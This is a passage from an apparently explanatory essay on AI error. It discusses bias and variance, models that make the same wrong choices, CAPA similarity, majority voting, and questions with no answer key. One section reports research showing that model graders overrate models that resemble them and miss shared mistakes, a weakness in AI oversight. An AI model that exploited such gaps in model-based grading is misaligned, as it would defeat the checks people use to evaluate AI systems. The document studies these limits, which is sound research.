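Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, tested the theory on tasks with known answers. They split each model's error into bias, its tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, its inconsistency between attempts:

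error = bias² + variance

Their measure of incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. This share can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For instance, if bias² falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error falls from 0.50 to 0.15, but variance's share of it rises from 20% to 33%.

The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and judged each question's difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As models grew, the share of their error that was scattered fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. So the experiments support the theory only for some tasks.

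Reasoning length had a clearer effect. Across all the models and tasks, errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. When the researchers combined up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change.

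These results seem to conflict with the Fermi experiment, where nearly all the error was consistent, but the tasks may explain the difference. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning and asked for quantities that a model either estimates well or doesn't. In a long chain of reasoning, a small slip at any step can change the result. Repeated attempts should therefore help more with a long calculation than with a fact the model has learned wrongly.

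A better model comes closer to its training objective, so both its variance and its departures from that objective should shrink. But Hägele and colleagues warn that if the objective itself is wrong, the error from the objective remains and eventually dominates. They thought this error was negligible in their tasks, which had reliable answers. It would be larger when a model inherits a misconception that is common in the training text and that raters share.

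### When different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking a different company's model is a better check than asking the same one again. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
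|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. According to the researchers' statistical model for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

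Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more careful measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the raw rate of agreement makes them look more alike than they are. The researchers' measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

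The observed agreement between two models on a question is calculated by multiplying the probabilities they give to each option and adding up the products. The overall figure is the average over all questions. This measure takes account of confidence, so if one model gives an option 51% and the other gives it 49%, they count as similar even though their top answers differ.

Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If their average probabilities for the correct answer are p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options, it is

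p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means that two models are no more alike than unrelated models, and 1 is the maximum. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions have a chance agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.65. If they agree on 80% of questions, their CAPA is 0.42. Two models that are each right only half the time have a chance agreement of 0.33, so the same 80% agreement gives them a CAPA of 0.70.

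These shared mistakes affect the common practice of using one model to grade another. If both models make the same mistake, the grader marks the wrong answer as correct. In one case Goel and colleagues describe, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine graders in the study gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

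Manrique and colleagues found similar agreement among newer models. On the 305 multiple-choice questions in their law test, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one.

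The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but in their results the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above the average model's 74.6%. Someone with an answer key could have picked Gemini, which did better, but without one, a vote would have been a much better choice than a model picked at random.

### How much of the agreement comes from the questions

Agreement on wrong answers doesn't prove that models share a misconception, because test writers deliberately include tempting wrong options. If one wrong option is plausible and the others are silly, otherwise unrelated models that get the question wrong will choose the plausible one. CAPA's chance level doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

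In *FinExam-10K* (2026), the most popular wrong option typically attracted 92% of the wrong votes on 369 hard questions from finance exams. Random choice would have given it about 61%, because there were few options and some option always comes out ahead. The paper notes that exam writers design wrong options around plausible mistakes, which may by itself lead different models to the same wrong answer. The 87% in the Colombian test needs similar caution. If it is the share of erring models that chose the most popular wrong option, the figure expected by chance is well above one in three. For two models that erred and three wrong options, it would be 67%.

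Tempting wrong options may also partly explain why the errors of more accurate models overlap more. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong are more likely to have a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Their remaining errors would then overlap more even if the models had not become more alike.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for tempting wrong options. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. The pairs still failed together more often than this predicted. The excess was modest, about 0.14 on a scale with a maximum of 1. It was about half as large in pairs whose writing shared the fewest patterns as in pairs whose writing shared the most,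 so some models are more useful than others for checking a given model's answers.

Models don't always make the same mistakes. On the visual puzzles in *Mind's Eye* (2026), they chose each wrong option about equally often, including those designed as traps. One possible reason is that training text contains many misconceptions about history or medicine but few about how a particular shape looks when rotated.

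Some evidence suggests that models share a bias toward familiar names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave 22 models questions whose wrong options were better known than the right answer. About 29% of the errors were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the wrong options were less well known. Those errors probably came from a bias toward the familiar option rather than from missing knowledge. This bias would lead models from different companies to make the same mistakes, because they all learn from similar text.

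Sometimes the models agree because they are right and the test is wrong. Bradley examined the results of 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. A developer could therefore find faulty questions by looking for those on which nearly all models choose the same answer and it differs from the key. But Bradley calls these cases exceptional. All 37 models were wrong on 160 questions, and on most of those they were far from agreeing on an answer.

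### When combining models helps

Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve, but they don't always make it useless. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a simple rule for the limit. If the votes of n models have a correlation of γ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent votes. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 models are worth about ten independent ones. The vote can still approach the truth if each model is more likely than not to be right on every kind of question, though it gets there more slowly. But if some kinds of question mislead most of the models, adding more of them makes the wrong answer more certain.

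*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to voting, reporting that agreement between different models can identify correct reasoning better than process reward models, which are networks trained to score each step. Success depends on how accurate the models are, how often they err on the same questions, and how often they then give the same wrong answer. The last factor matters most for deciding when to trust a vote, because a large majority is good evidence of truth when wrong answers vary, but can also form around a false answer when they don't.

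In practice, which models are on a panel matters more than how many there are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that panels combining leading commercial models with openly available ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate votes. It also found that treating each vote as separate evidence exaggerates certainty. In up to 28% of comparisons between two AI systems, one system was significantly better under this method but not under a test that allowed for shared errors.

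A weak model can make a panel worse even if its mistakes are unusual. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than with teams made from each model alone. But no mixture did significantly better than a team made only from its best member.

### Questions with no timely check

Answers to some important questions can't be checked against an answer key, an experiment or a result that arrives in time. We can test a program, but no comparable test can settle whether it is wrong to create a person who will have a difficult life. Philosophers still disagree about whether moral questions have true answers. The results of a long-range strategy, such as a country's response to a new technology, may take decades to appear. Even then, nobody can see what would have happened under a different strategy.

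Developers can still train models on such questions, but the reward has to come from people's ratings or from reward models that imitate them. Yin and colleagues found that such rewards were what improved open-ended answers. On an unsettled question, however, a rater can recognise a contradiction or a missed objection but can't tell whether the conclusion is true. Agreement between models is weak evidence here as well, since they learned from the same philosophers' writing and from similar raters.

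One view is that AI competence will lag in philosophy and long-range strategy. Current models learn much less from each example than people do and make up for it with enormous amounts of data and feedback. These are easy to produce in games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate new problems and check the results within seconds, but very scarce in philosophy and long-range strategy. On this view, AI systems could become better than any person at inventing powerful technologies while their judgement about whether and how to use them remained mediocre. People might not notice the gap, because a system that is nearly always right about code would sound just as confident about ethics.

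The opposing view is that general reasoning will carry over to subjects such as philosophy and strategy. Much of philosophy consists of spotting invalid steps, separating two meanings of a word and finding counterexamples, and mathematics requires the same skills. Strategy depends partly on arithmetic, probability and knowledge of history, all of which a model can practise on questions with known answers. Models have improved at programming after training on mathematics, which shows that some skills do transfer between subjects. AI systems have also become good at forecasting events a few months ahead, which requires judgement under uncertainty.

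These examples aren't conclusive, because researchers could observe the transfer only where they could score the results, such as by running tests on programs or comparing short-range forecasts with outcomes. Better reasoning should also help more with some parts of a hard question than with others. It can show that two moral principles conflict, but someone who accepts both can't decide which to give up by logic alone. A model's choice will depend on its inductive bias, its training text and its raters' preferences.

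How far AI competence lags may therefore depend on whether people can find partial checks. They could test whether a model gives the same moral verdict when the order of the cases changes, whether it finds a known flaw in an argument for a conclusion it favours, or whether it changes its answer in response to good arguments but not bad ones. A model trained only on text from before 1950 could advise on the decisions of that period, and historians could compare its advice with what followed. Such tests would catch careless or biased reasoning, but a model that reasoned carefully from a false premise could pass most of them.
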